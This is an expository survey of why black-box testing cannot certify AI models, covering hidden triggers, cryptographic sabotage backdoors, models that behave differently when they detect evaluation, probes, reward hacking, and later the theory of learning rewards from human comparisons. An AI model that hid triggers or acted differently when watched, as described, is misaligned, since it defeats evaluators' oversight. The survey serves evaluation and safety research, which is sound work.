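Suppose a tester runs $T$ of the $N$ prompts in a set, possibly choosing them at random, and the model always answers a given prompt the same way. When she tests a perfect model, the prompts' probabilities of being chosen add up to at most $T$, so at least one prompt has a probability of at most $T/N$. A second model fails on that prompt but gives the same answers as the perfect model on all others. She can tell the two models apart only if she runs that prompt. If she certifies the perfect model with 95% probability, she also certifies the flawed one with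 probability at least $95\% - T/N$.

With $10^{20}$ sensible prompts of 20 tokens and a billion tests, the fraction of prompts tested, $T/N$, is one in 100 billion. Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers doesn't help. A model that fails on only one prompt gives the same answers as a perfect model until the tester reaches that prompt, so those answers lead the tester to the same next prompt with either model.

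### Simple models can hide many errors

This argument lets the flawed model be any function, whereas real models have a limited number of parameters. Wu and colleagues prove that a model's simplicity alone does not guarantee that testing will reveal its errors.

They study Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that turn a string of bits into a single output bit. The circuit has $n$ input bits, so it has $2^n$ possible inputs, and it has at most $s$ gates. An output of 1 stands for a failure. The tester wants to estimate the number of failing inputs to within a tolerance $M(s)$, which may grow with the size of the circuit. For large $n$, and $s$ at least some constant times $n$, no tester who makes $T$ queries can do this with probability 2/3 for every such circuit if

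$$T \cdot (2M(s) + 1) \le 2^{n-2}.$$

The proof treats each input as a whole number written in binary. It uses two circuits, one that never fails and one that fails on a block of $2M(s)+1$ consecutive numbers starting at a random place. The second circuit needs few gates because it only checks whether the input is at least the first number in the block and at most the last.

Suppose a fair coin decides which circuit the tester gets. If her strategy is fixed, she asks the same $T$ questions whenever she sees no failures, and by the condition above these hit the random block with probability at most about 1/4. If they all miss, she gives the same estimate for both circuits. The true counts are 0 and $2M(s)+1$, and no number is within $M(s)$ of both, so her estimate is wrong for at least one circuit. She is therefore wrong at least about 3/8 of the time, which is more than the 1/3 allowed. A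 tester who randomizes is choosing among fixed strategies, so she does no better on average.

If a circuit takes $n = 100$ input bits, about as much information as six tokens carry, a tester with a trillion queries could not reliably distinguish a circuit that never fails from one that fails on 300 quadrillion inputs, even though a trillion is far more than the number of bits needed to write the circuit down. Each query reveals little because almost all queries would get the same answer wherever the block of failing inputs was.

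Those 300 quadrillion inputs are only about one in four trillion of all inputs. By the rule of three, a trillion random tests without a failure would rule out a failure rate above three in a trillion, even for a circuit designed to deceive the tester. Testing can therefore show that failures are a tiny share of inputs, but in a space this large their number can still be enormous. Wu and colleagues expect similar results to hold for neural networks, including transformers, but have not proved them.

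### Conditions that are rare in tests and common in use

A tiny share of failing inputs may do little harm if users rarely send them. But in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) considers failures triggered by a condition that is rare in testing but common in use. One example is a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region.

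The trigger is present in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of test prompts and at least a share $\delta$ of real ones. $L$ is the difference between the model's failure rates with and without the trigger. A passive evaluator draws $m$ independent prompts from the test distribution and uses the answers to estimate the average failure rate in real use. Srivastava proves that, whatever formula she uses, there is a model for which her expected error is at least

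$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The proof compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except when the prompt contains the trigger, where it fails more often. With probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, none of the $m$ test prompts contains the trigger. In that case the evaluator has the same evidence about both models and must give the same estimate, although their true failure rates in use differ by at least $\delta L$. Her errors on the two models then add up to at least $\delta L$, so they average at least $\delta L/2$. Multiplying by the probability gives a bound of $(\delta L/2)(1-\varepsilon)^m$. The published bound is half as large because Srivastava first turns the estimate into a choice between the two models.

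Suppose an obscure field makes up a fifth of real requests but only one in 1,000 test prompts, and the model always invents citations there and never elsewhere. The published bound on the expected error is 4.5 percentage points after 100 tests, 1.8 points after 1,000 and 0.25 points after 3,000.

The bound falls because a larger sample is more likely to include the trigger. Since $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-m\varepsilon}$, the chance of missing it is at most $\eta$ once

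$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a 95% chance of including the trigger requires $\ln(20)/0.001$, or 2,996 prompts, and a 99% chance requires 4,606. This is the rule of three again. For a trigger that appears in one test prompt in a billion, a 95% chance requires about 3 billion prompts.

Srivastava suggests using estimates of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to work out how much testing is enough. But an evaluator who can estimate how common a trigger is must already know what it is, so she could write prompts that contain it. The bound matters most for triggers nobody has thought of, and she has no values to put into the formula for those.

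One possible trigger is a prompt that doesn't look like a test. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if a model can react to signs of being tested, good behaviour in a finite test is compatible with many different ways of behaving elsewhere. To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to make a small Llama model comply when the prompt made the evaluation explicit and behave differently when the same intention was only implied.

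The conversations that Williams and colleagues gave to GPT-5.2 provide a rough idea of $\varepsilon$ for this trigger. In each type of conventional evaluation, at most 1.1% of conversations passed as real use, so an evaluator would need at least 270 such conversations for a 95% chance of including one that passes. Replaying real conversations largely removes this problem.

### Choosing prompts and reading internals

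An adaptive evaluator, who can choose any prompt she likes, isn't limited by the rarity of snow in a test set, because she can simply try snow. To defeat her, Srivastava scatters the trigger over the whole prompt space with a random hash function, so that every new prompt has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of containing it, however she chose it. With $m$ queries her chance of finding it is at most $m\varepsilon$, and her expected error in the worst case is at least

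$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1 - m\varepsilon).$$

This bound has $\varepsilon$ where the passive bound has $\delta$. A trigger scattered evenly over all prompts is, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so missing it matters much less. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $L = 1$ and 100 queries, the bound is 0.02 percentage points.

Srivastava relies on cryptography to construct a trigger that is common in use but that an adaptive tester can't find. The construction uses a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each prompt has two parts, and the model misbehaves when the first part equals the function's output on the second. Someone with the key can find a matching second part for any first part, so every prompt in use could contain the trigger. A tester without the key has to guess, provided she also can't compute the function herself. If she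 could, she could pick any second part and compute the first part that matches it. The construction models deliberate sabotage, since an accidental failure would not depend on a secret key.

For evaluators who can read the model's internals, Srivastava considers a probe, a classifier that flags prompts where the model's internal state suggests the trigger is present. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to the share of real prompts that the probe flags gives an estimate of the share that contain the trigger.

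This requires known values of the probe's sensitivity and specificity, as well as a sample of prompts from real use, which the black-box evaluator in these theorems doesn't have. Evaluators usually measure sensitivity by running the probe on prompts known to contain the trigger, but if she had those, she would already have found the trigger. She could plant a trigger in a copy of the model and measure the probe's sensitivity to it, but she would then have to assume that the probe detects an unknown trigger equally well.

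To calculate a failure rate from the share of triggers, the evaluator also needs to know how often the model fails when the trigger is present. Srivastava's correction for this is wrong. If a probe has no false alarms and catches half the triggers, the average failure rate on the flagged prompts is already correct, but the formula doubles it. The sample size Srivastava derives for estimating the overall failure rate therefore lacks a valid proof. An evaluator who can grade answers to a random sample of real prompts doesn't need a probe, since she can count the failures, but a probe could still help if grading is expensive.

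### Rare states in large task spaces

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) reaches a related result using a different model, in which people and AI systems exchange messages until they roughly agree on the expected value of each of several objectives. Each task has $D$ possible states, where a state might be a prompt and a record of the tools the system used. The participants start with different beliefs about how likely each state is and learn about one another's beliefs by sampling.

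Nayebi proves that two participants whose beliefs differ by a total of $\nu$ may need on the order of $1/\nu$ samples before their first message. The whole disagreement may concern one state with a probability of about $\nu$, which a smaller sample would usually miss. Nayebi then constructs a case where $\nu$ is about $e^{-D}$, with $D$ the number of states, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with $D$. For 50 states, it is about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

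The exponential sample requirement comes from making one state extremely unlikely, and a system can have many states without any being that unlikely. If 50 states were equally likely, 150 samples would have a 95% chance of including any particular one. If every outcome is scored between 0 and 1, a state with probability $e^{-50}$ has almost no effect on the average score.

Such a state matters if the harm is far outside that scale, or if something, such as training, steers the system towards it. In reward hacking, a system earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend, often by exploiting situations they never checked. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large task spaces, because finite samples systematically under-cover rare states with high losses. The sampling result proves that a sample can miss such a state, but not that training will lead a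 system to find and exploit it.

Nayebi recommends concentrating tests on the parts of the prompt space that matter most for safety, with a separate error limit for each part, instead of covering the space evenly. This uses a limited testing budget well when people know where the dangers are, but it helps less with dangers nobody has identified.

### Are trained models like the worst cases?

The models in these theorems have errors hidden in a random block of inputs. Srivastava accepts that nobody trains a model this way, and states that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. Accidental errors usually have causes, and a cause tends to affect many prompts. Kim and colleagues, for example, traced most of one model's failures on a juggling problem to a single fraction. A tester who notices a few such failures can look for more, which would be impossible if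 a hash function had scattered them.

Real models can still behave badly in parts of the prompt space that ordinary testing would miss. Angell and colleagues, for instance, found that rewording a request could raise the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude. An evaluator therefore can't safely assume that a trained model behaves consistently everywhere. To get a guarantee, she needs a specific assumption linking the answers she has seen to those she hasn't.

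Wu and colleagues give an example where such a link works. A parity function outputs whether a fixed subset of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If we know that a model computes some parity function, but not whether it is the right one, each random test has a 50% chance of exposing a wrong one. The chance that a wrong function passes twenty random tests is less than one in a million, however many possible inputs there are.

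The assumption is very strong, because a model that is almost a parity function could hide errors just as a circuit can. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, weakens it by using self-correctors, which computer scientists originally developed for checking programs. Suppose a model $f$ agrees with some parity function on 99% of inputs. To find that function's value at $x$, pick a random string of bits $r$ and compute

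$$f(x \oplus r) \oplus f(r),$$

where $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. For a true parity function, this always equals $f(x)$. The inputs $r$ and $x \oplus r$ are each completely random, so the model errs on at least one of them with a probability of at most 2%, even if $x$ itself is an input on which it always fails. Taking the majority result from 11 random strings reduces the chance of a wrong answer to less than one in 10 million.

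Sampling can establish that a model is accurate on average, and self-correction turns this into reliable answers on every input. The guarantee covers only the corrected answers, so the model's own answer at $x$ may still be wrong.

Talwar uses the method for a different problem, where the model may have trained on the test questions. A model could memorize the correct answers to those questions and compute the wrong parity function on all other inputs. The self-corrector exposes this because it works out the answer to a test question from the model's answers to other inputs. But it depends on an exact algebraic rule connecting those answers, and no such rule connects the answers to ordinary-language requests for references. The closest common practice Talwar mentions is shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions.

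### Links that can be checked

Smoothness would be a natural link between a language model's behavior on tested and untested prompts, but test results can't confirm it. Developers can establish some other links more easily by building them into the system.

The simplest way to get a guarantee is to restrict what users can enter. Suppose a transit agency replaces its chatbot's text box with five menus of 20 options each. Users can then make only 3.2 million possible requests, and the agency can test them all. If the model's answers to the same request vary, one good answer doesn't guarantee that the next will be good. The agency could instead generate one answer to each request, check it, and store it for users, which would make the guarantee as reliable as the checks.

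Even when users can type anything, a few inputs may account for most use. Talwar proves that when a model may have trained on the test set and the evaluator sees only its answers to that set, evaluation can be accurate only if a limited number of distinct inputs make up nearly all of the distribution. Single words come close to meeting this condition. In a collection of Reddit posts with 3.46 million distinct words, the 1,000 most common account for nearly three quarters of all occurrences, and the 100,000 most common for nearly 99%. Longer prompts repeat much less often. Talwar cites a finding that over 30% of ChatGPT prompts fall into 66 types of task, but two prompts of the same type can get very different answers.

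Formal verification uses a program's code to prove that a property holds for every input, so Wu and colleagues' theorem about black-box testing doesn't apply to it. Anyone who could read the flawed circuit would find the two comparisons that define its block of errors. Wu and colleagues cite work from 2017 that applied formal verification to neural networks, but those networks were tiny compared with today's language models.

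A developer can more easily verify a small program that controls what the model can send. For example, a filter could block any answer containing a reference whose identifier is not in a bibliographic database. A proof that the filter works would cover every prompt, including those that no one has tested, and would require no assumptions about the model. But it would cover only what the filter checks. The filter would let through a reference that credits a real paper to the wrong authors, an error that Topaz and colleagues often found.

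Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, cannot yet certify that a model has no harmful triggers. Srivastava lists several methods for finding planted triggers. One looks for clusters in the model's internal activations, another looks for a distinctive pattern in its weights, and a third checks how the model's answers respond to small changes in the input. Each can find a trigger that leaves the kind of trace it looks for, but the scattered trigger is designed to leave none of these traces. A clean result would be a certificate only if someone showed that every harmful trigger must leave a trace the method can detect.

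### Uncertified does not mean unsafe

The impossibility theorems show that a flawed model could pass a given test, but not how likely it is that the model under test is flawed. Santos-Grueiro makes the same point about models that react to being tested, and stresses that the result does not make behavioural tests uninformative.

How much clean test results lower the probability of a hidden trigger depends on how often the trigger would appear in the test prompts. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a trigger that always causes a visible failure. If the trigger would appear in one test prompt in 1,000, a model with the trigger has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. By Bayes' rule, 3,000 clean results lower the probability that the model has the trigger from 1% to about 0.05%. If the trigger would appear in only one test prompt in a billion, a model with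 the trigger would almost certainly pass, and the probability stays at about 1%.

The evaluator has not certified the model in either case, but testing has given her no reason to think it more dangerous than before. For the rarer trigger, her conclusion depends almost entirely on the 1% she started with. Evidence for that number has to come from outside the test, for example from how the developer trained the model, who could have tampered with it, and how often investigators have found hidden triggers in similar models.

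## Learning a reward function from human comparisons

Developers use human judgments to train language models as well as to test them. They fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model further to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so fitting it requires assumptions much like those used to estimate the failure rate at an untested prompt. The results below assume that everyone shares one preference function and that differences between people's choices are random noise.

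### The Bradley-Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model of such choices in 1952. Each answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,a)$, and only the difference in reward affects the choice:

$$\Pr(a \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}.$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A difference of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%.

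Adding 5 to the reward of every answer leaves all these probabilities unchanged. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, the added amount can even differ from prompt to prompt. Comparisons therefore identify only differences in reward, so they can show that one answer is better than another, but not whether both are good or both are harmful.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) sets the reward level by convention, requiring the rewards of all possible answers to a prompt to add up to zero. *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) instead gives people a third option whose reward is fixed at zero. If people often choose it over both answers, both must have low rewards. The third option makes reward levels comparable across prompts, as long as it is worth the same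 for every prompt.

The model also rules out cycles. If people usually prefer $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, then under the model they must usually prefer $a$ to $c$. But an apparent cycle can come from a change of context. *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with three tennis players who all peak at 25. Player $a$ tends to beat $b$ when both are 25, $b$ at 25 tends to beat $c$ at 20, and $c$ at 25 tends to beat $a$ at 30. A score that depends on both the player and their age fits all three results.

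A single comparison gives at most one bit of information. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 600 comparisons are enough to identify the preferred answer with 95% confidence if it wins 55% of the time, and ten are enough if it wins 90% of the time. Measuring the size of the difference in reward is harder when one answer nearly always wins. After 100 comparisons, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.2 for an evenly matched pair and 0.46 when one answer wins 95% of the time.

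### Three assumptions and their rates

The simplest assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as the numbers that a language model computes just before its last layer. The developer must then estimate only the $d$ weights. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) measures the squared error in the estimated reward differences, averaged over the pairs that people compared. With $n$ comparisons, the best possible rate for this error is of order $d/n$.

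If only $k$ of the features matter, and the developer doesn't know which, Yao and colleagues prove that the best rate is of order

$$\frac{k\log(d/k)}{n}.$$

If the reward is a smooth function of the $d$ features but its form is unknown, Stone's rate $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ applies again. Proving this for comparisons took extra work. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the usual theory of deep regression does not carry over directly, because a single network has to score both answers. Luo, Fang and colleagues prove that a suitable network achieves Stone's exponent, up to logarithmic factors. Observing only one bit per comparison, and no reward levels, therefore worsens the constant but not the exponent. An earlier bound by Luo, Ge and colleagues has half that exponent.

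The table compares the three assumptions for 100,000 comparisons and 2,048 features, with $k = 100$, $\beta = 2$ and all constants ignored.

| Assumption about the reward | Squared error | Typical error | Data needed to halve the typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of all 2,048 features | 0.020 | 0.14 | 4 times |
| Weighted sum of 100 unknown features | 0.0030 | 0.055 | 4 times |
| Smooth function of unknown form | 0.98 | 0.99 | about $10^{309}$ times |

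If the true difference is 1, the chance of winning is 73%. Overestimating the difference by the typical error raises the estimated chance to 76% in the first row, 74% in the second and 88% in the third. If only 100 features are relevant, about 15,000 comparisons would give the same accuracy as 100,000 comparisons with the full weighted sum.

The method that achieves the best sparse rate has to try every set of $k$ features, which is not feasible. Yao and colleagues also study a practical method, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, and the developer doesn't need to know $k$. This method achieves nearly the best rate if the features aren't too strongly correlated. Without that condition, the proven rate is only $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$.

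The penalty was tested on reward models built from small language models. It raised accuracy by at least 3% when only the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 features, was trained, and by 0.9% when the whole model was trained.

This modestly supports the idea that few features matter. On one dataset, the share of features with nonzero weights rose from about 4.5% with 800 comparisons to 7.5% with 3,200. The researchers weakened the penalty as the data grew, which allows more nonzero weights, so we can't infer a fixed $k$ from these shares. Sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates, because replacing the features with mixtures of one another can make every weight nonzero while leaving the weighted sum equally accurate.

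### Low-dimensional structure and fading components

Li, Ji and colleagues study systems that take several actions in a row. They study how to estimate the total reward that a proposed policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, would earn, using records from a different policy. They have two datasets. One contains $K$ transitions, each recording a situation, an action and the situation that followed. The other contains human choices between two actions in a given situation, with the zero-reward option as a third choice.

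They first fit a neural network to the human choices to get a reward function. Then they work backwards from the last step, training another network to estimate the value of each action as its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next step. They assume that the situations and actions, however many coordinates they have, lie on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface, and that the values have smoothness $\alpha$. The main part of the error from the transitions is then of order

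$$K^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}.$$

This is Stone's rate for the typical error, with the intrinsic dimension in place of the number of coordinates.

Recording transitions requires no human judgment. The human choices add a separate error. Li, Ji and colleagues assume that the reward is a smooth function of $\tilde d$ smooth features and calculate that, with $n$ choices and smoothness $\tilde\alpha$, the squared error is of order $n^{-2\tilde\alpha/(2\tilde\alpha+2\tilde d)}$. They suggest this rate explains why a small set of human judgments is enough to fine-tune a large model, since the reward may depend on few features even when the world is complicated.

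The stated rate can't be right if the network also has to learn the features. Any smooth reward is a function of one smooth feature, namely itself, so every smooth reward would be learnable at the rate for $\tilde d = 1$. That is faster than Stone's lower bound allows when $d$ is above 2. The explanation is more plausible if the model already learned the right features in earlier training.

Bhatia, Guo and Steinhardt (2023), in *Reward Learning as Doubly Nonparametric Bandits*, prove a convergence rate that doesn't depend on dimension. "Doubly nonparametric" means that neither the reward function nor the policy has a fixed number of parameters. The learner chooses $n$ policies to try, gets a noisy numerical score for each, fits a reward function to the scores, and picks the policy with the highest estimated reward. The loss is how far this policy's reward falls short of the best policy's.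 The result does not apply directly to comparisons, which lack the information about reward levels that numerical scores carry.

Their method splits the functions into components, much as one can split a sound into frequencies. Suppose the influence of the $j$-th component falls like $j^{-b}$. The learner measures the first $J$ components $n/J$ times each and ignores the rest. Each measured component has a variance of order $J/n$, which adds up to $J^2/n$, and ignoring the others costs at most about $J^{-b}$. The two balance at $J = n^{1/(b+2)}$, where the loss is of order

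$$n^{-b/(b+2)}.$$

Extra dimensions hardly matter because they add only components with very little influence. This rate applies when the learner may use any policy up to a certain size. For more restricted sets of policies, Bhatia and colleagues prove only a rate equal to its square root.

They tested the theory in a simulation with $b = 0.75$, where it predicts that the loss falls like $n^{-0.27}$. As $n$ rose from 256 to 4,096, the loss fell like $n^{-0.28}$. For a fixed $n$, it levelled off as the number of dimensions rose from 32 to 8,192. The simulation had the decay built in, so it supports the calculation but isn't evidence that human preferences have components that decay. Even with such decay, halving the loss takes about 13 times as many queries. The method also requires knowing in advance which components matter most, because the learner chooses all its queries before it receives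 any scores.

### Where people made the comparisons

Yao and colleagues average the error over the pairs that people compared, but the error can be much larger on other kinds of answer. Suppose only 16 of a dataset's 10,000 comparisons are between a short answer and a long one. Even if the reward model scores the differences within each group exactly, it has to learn the difference between the groups from those 16 comparisons. The standard error of that difference is at least $2/\sqrt{16} = 0.5$, and an error of 0.5 would make the model predict that one of two equally good answers wins 62% of the time. If no comparisons linked the groups, more data within each group wouldn't help estimate the difference between them.

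Luo, Ge and colleagues account for this by treating answers as points in a network and comparisons as links between them. They compute a connectivity score, which is zero if the network splits into separate parts. Their error bound is inversely proportional to this score, so the bound becomes very large when people have rarely compared some answers with the rest.

A reward model doesn't need exact differences to rank answers correctly. It gets a pair right whenever its error is smaller than the true difference $\Delta$. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) uses this to bound the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly. For any $t > 0$,

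$$\text{accuracy} \ge \Pr(|\Delta| \ge t) - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{t^2}.$$

A separate bound on the mean squared error rises with the complexity of the reward model and falls with connectivity. If the mean squared error is 0.020, as in the table's first row, and 90% of pairs differ by at least 0.5, the model ranks at least 82% of pairs correctly.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) points out that developers influence both the differences and the connectivity when they choose which answers to pair. For example, pairing very good answers with poor ones gives clear results but may leave few comparisons among the good answers.

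Clear preferences also make it easier to pick the best answer. In general, Luo, Ge and colleagues' bound on the loss from picking a wrong answer is proportional to the cube root of the squared error. When the best answer nearly always wins clearly, the bound approaches the squared error. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.1 in the first case and 0.001 in the second. In their simulation, the loss increased when more of the training comparisons were close to coin tosses. They suggest that developers may need to filter out ambiguous comparisons. But filtering also removes evidence that people find two answers about equally good.

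Training a language model on the reward changes its answers, which may then differ from those that people compared. Li, Ji and colleagues multiply the error by a factor that measures this mismatch. The factor resembles the $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ from reweighting test prompts, but it is often much smaller because it counts only differences that can be measured with the functions in their model.

### Asking where it matters

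Developers could collect more comparisons where the reward model is weakest, but they have to know where that is. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) calculates how many prompts developers need when they have a way to identify the relevant ones.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people prefer longer or shorter answers in one field, which makes up a share $\alpha$ of prompts. In that field, each comparison favours the truly better length with probability $\frac12 + \varepsilon$. In all other fields, length makes no difference. If she can recognize the relevant prompts, she collects $T$ comparisons there and goes with the majority, which is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2T\varepsilon^2}$. To make the expected loss $R$ times smaller than the loss from a wrong choice, she has to draw about

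$$\frac{1}{2\alpha\varepsilon^2}\log R$$

prompts. Only a share $\alpha$ of these need human labels. With $\alpha = 1\%$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $R = 20$, she would look through 15,000 prompts and collect 150 labels.

If she can't recognize the field, she could count how often people choose the longer answer across all prompts. The preference then shrinks from 10 percentage points to 0.1, and by the same calculation she would need 1.5 million labels. A better method might need fewer, since Gaikwad's lower bound for this case is only about 2,000.

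The calculation works only if the labels are more likely to favor the better answer. Under Gaikwad's printed definition, they are more likely to favor the worse answer in one of the two possible cases. With two answers to choose from, the labels would then have the same distribution in both cases, so no number of them would show which case was true.

Choosing queries adaptively doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Paul Christiano and others in which random queries could match or beat adaptive ones.

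### Learning from cheaper judgments

Expert comparisons are expensive, so developers often use judgments from less qualified people as a proxy. These judgments can be systematically wrong. For example, people tend to prefer longer answers even when those answers are less informative. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions under which proxy data still reduce the amount of expert data needed.

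They illustrate the conditions with a student doctor and an experienced one. Two patients describe the same recurring morning headache in different words. Both doctors recognize that the cases are alike. The student blames stress and prescribes painkillers, while the experienced doctor orders a blood test. The student's advice is wrong, but it still shows which patients have similar cases.

- The student and the expert must group prompts in exactly the same way, so that two prompts get the same distribution of answers from one if and only if they do from the other.
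- Every distribution of answers that the expert gives to some prompt must be one that the student gives to some prompt, even if to the wrong one.
- A small number of coordinates, $D$, must be enough to describe these distributions.
- Prompts that get similar answers from the student must also get fairly similar answers from the expert.

Developers can then train a model on plentiful student data and use expert data only to learn an adapter, a function that converts the student's $D$ coordinates into the expert's. The bound on the amount of expert data grows exponentially with $D$, rather than with the dimension of a general-purpose embedding as it would without the student data. For an accuracy of 0.1, ignoring constants, the exponential factor is $10^3$ when $D = 3$ and $10^{10}$ for a ten-dimensional embedding.

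The comparison assumes that the groups have already been learned perfectly from the student data, and Zhu and colleagues report no experiments. The first condition is also hard to meet. If the student gave the same advice for morning and evening headaches but the expert gave different advice, the adapter would receive identical coordinates for both and couldn't separate them. Zhu and colleagues would not expect crowd workers without medical training to meet this condition.

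### Are human values low-dimensional?

The essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that AI systems can learn human values only because those values depend on a small number of dimensions. It proposes that evolution shaped motivation through a few narrow channels in the brain so that small genetic changes could alter behaviour.

The numerical argument uses a bound by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a reward function by watching an expert act. If the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ features and the expert plans about $H$ steps ahead, it is enough to watch

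$$m \ge \frac{2kH^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations to come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's performance with probability $1-\delta$. With $H = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 21 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features and 120 million for ten. The essay concludes that learning values with 1,000 dimensions would be hopeless.

That doesn't follow, because the bound gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and far fewer might be enough. The bound also grows only slightly faster than $k$. In the linear comparison model, 1,000 features take about 100 times as many comparisons as ten, which is a large increase but far smaller than the exponential growth in Stone's rate.

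The essay cites a study of language models in which keeping four components, which accounted for about 15% of the variance, reproduced nearly the full effect of preference training. A reply adds that training a model to write bad code can also make it give false medical advice, and that one or a few directions in the model's internal activations often control this change.

Another reply is that such a direction isn't a short description of goodness. A model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The direction works only because the rest of the model already contains the concept. This matters less for a developer who starts from a trained model, since her comparisons only have to establish how to weight concepts the model already has. If the model lacked a relevant concept, the comparisons would have to supply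 far more information.

Compression can also discard something people care about. If a representation gives two answers the same coordinates, a reward model that uses only those coordinates must score them equally, however many comparisons it has learned from. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) proves that adding dimensions never increases the loss caused by the representation, as long as the larger representation still separates every pair of answers that the smaller one did. But more dimensions can increase the error from limited data, so the best number of dimensions depends on how many comparisons are available.

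The essay suggests measuring how predictive accuracy improves with the number of comparisons. If values have about ten dimensions, the improvement should slow sharply after about 150 comparisons. But a value that decides only one comparison in 100 would barely affect that curve. A reward model that omitted it would do no better than chance on those comparisons and lose about half a percentage point of accuracy, even if those comparisons had the most serious consequences.

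### Accuracy on new kinds of prompt

*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models adjust to what a prompt asks for. Each test item has four responses in different styles, and a language model writes a prompt to suit each one. In an item on the definition of armed robbery, a terse, formal response goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one goes with a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, so there are 12 prompts per item.

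| Reward model | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 73.1% | 67.7% | 65.9% | 73.2% | 70.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% | 65.7% | 63.8% | 71.5% | 68.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.9% | 63.5% | 61.9% | 66.4% | 64.7% |

These figures are the share of pairs that each model ranked correctly, and guessing would give 50%. A reward model that always scored one style higher would also get 50% if the test judged every pair of responses under both of their prompts, because it would rank the pair correctly under one prompt and incorrectly under the other. The best of the three models ranked about 30% of pairs incorrectly.

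Fixed test sets like this cover only some kinds of prompt. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead search a large pool of unlabeled prompts for cases where two reward models disagree strongly. A judge decides which model is right, and a Bradley-Terry model turns these decisions into a ranking. This requires fewer labels because cases where both models agree can't show which is better. The method also revealed systematic failures on new prompts. But it can't find mistakes that the two models share, and because it selects unusual cases, a model's win rate doesn't measure its accuracy on ordinary prompts.

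## Estimating preferences that differ between people

People disagree about which answers are better, so a developer may want to know how preferences are distributed across the population. Describing that distribution can take many more numbers than describing one shared reward function. For example, if the reward is a weighted sum of ten features, a shared reward function has ten weights. But if the weights differ between people and each can be low, medium or high, there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible combinations, and the developer has to estimate how common each one is.

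### What single answers leave open

An even split between answers $a$ and $b$ can come from a population in which everyone is indifferent or from one divided evenly between people with firm, opposite preferences. If $q$ is a random person's probability of choosing $a$, each single choice is $a$ with probability $\mathbb{E}[q]$. This is 50% in both populations, so asking more people once each cannot distinguish the two.

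A second choice from each person would distinguish the indifferent population from the divided one, just as running each prompt twice separates the even model from the patchy one. If a person's two choices are independent given $q$, both are $a$ with probability $\mathbb{E}[q^2]$, which is 25% in the indifferent population and 50% in the divided one. If 20 people each make the same choice twice, indifference is a very poor explanation, because the chance of that happening among indifferent people is about one in a million. As with repeated trials of a task, $k$ choices per person determine only the averages of $q, q^2, \dots, q^k$ across people.

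People may remember their first choice and repeat it. The developer can avoid this by varying the prompt, for example by offering a short and a long answer to each of several questions. If some people prefer short answers and others prefer long ones, each person's choices will tend to match across questions. This method works only if a person's preference about length carries over from one question to another.

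The developer therefore needs data that record which person made each choice. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) presents such a dataset, with 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five countries. The dataset's page, *Community Alignment*, reports more than 3,000 annotators, so each made fewer than 80 comparisons on average. Several people judged the same prompts, and annotators explained their choices in words.

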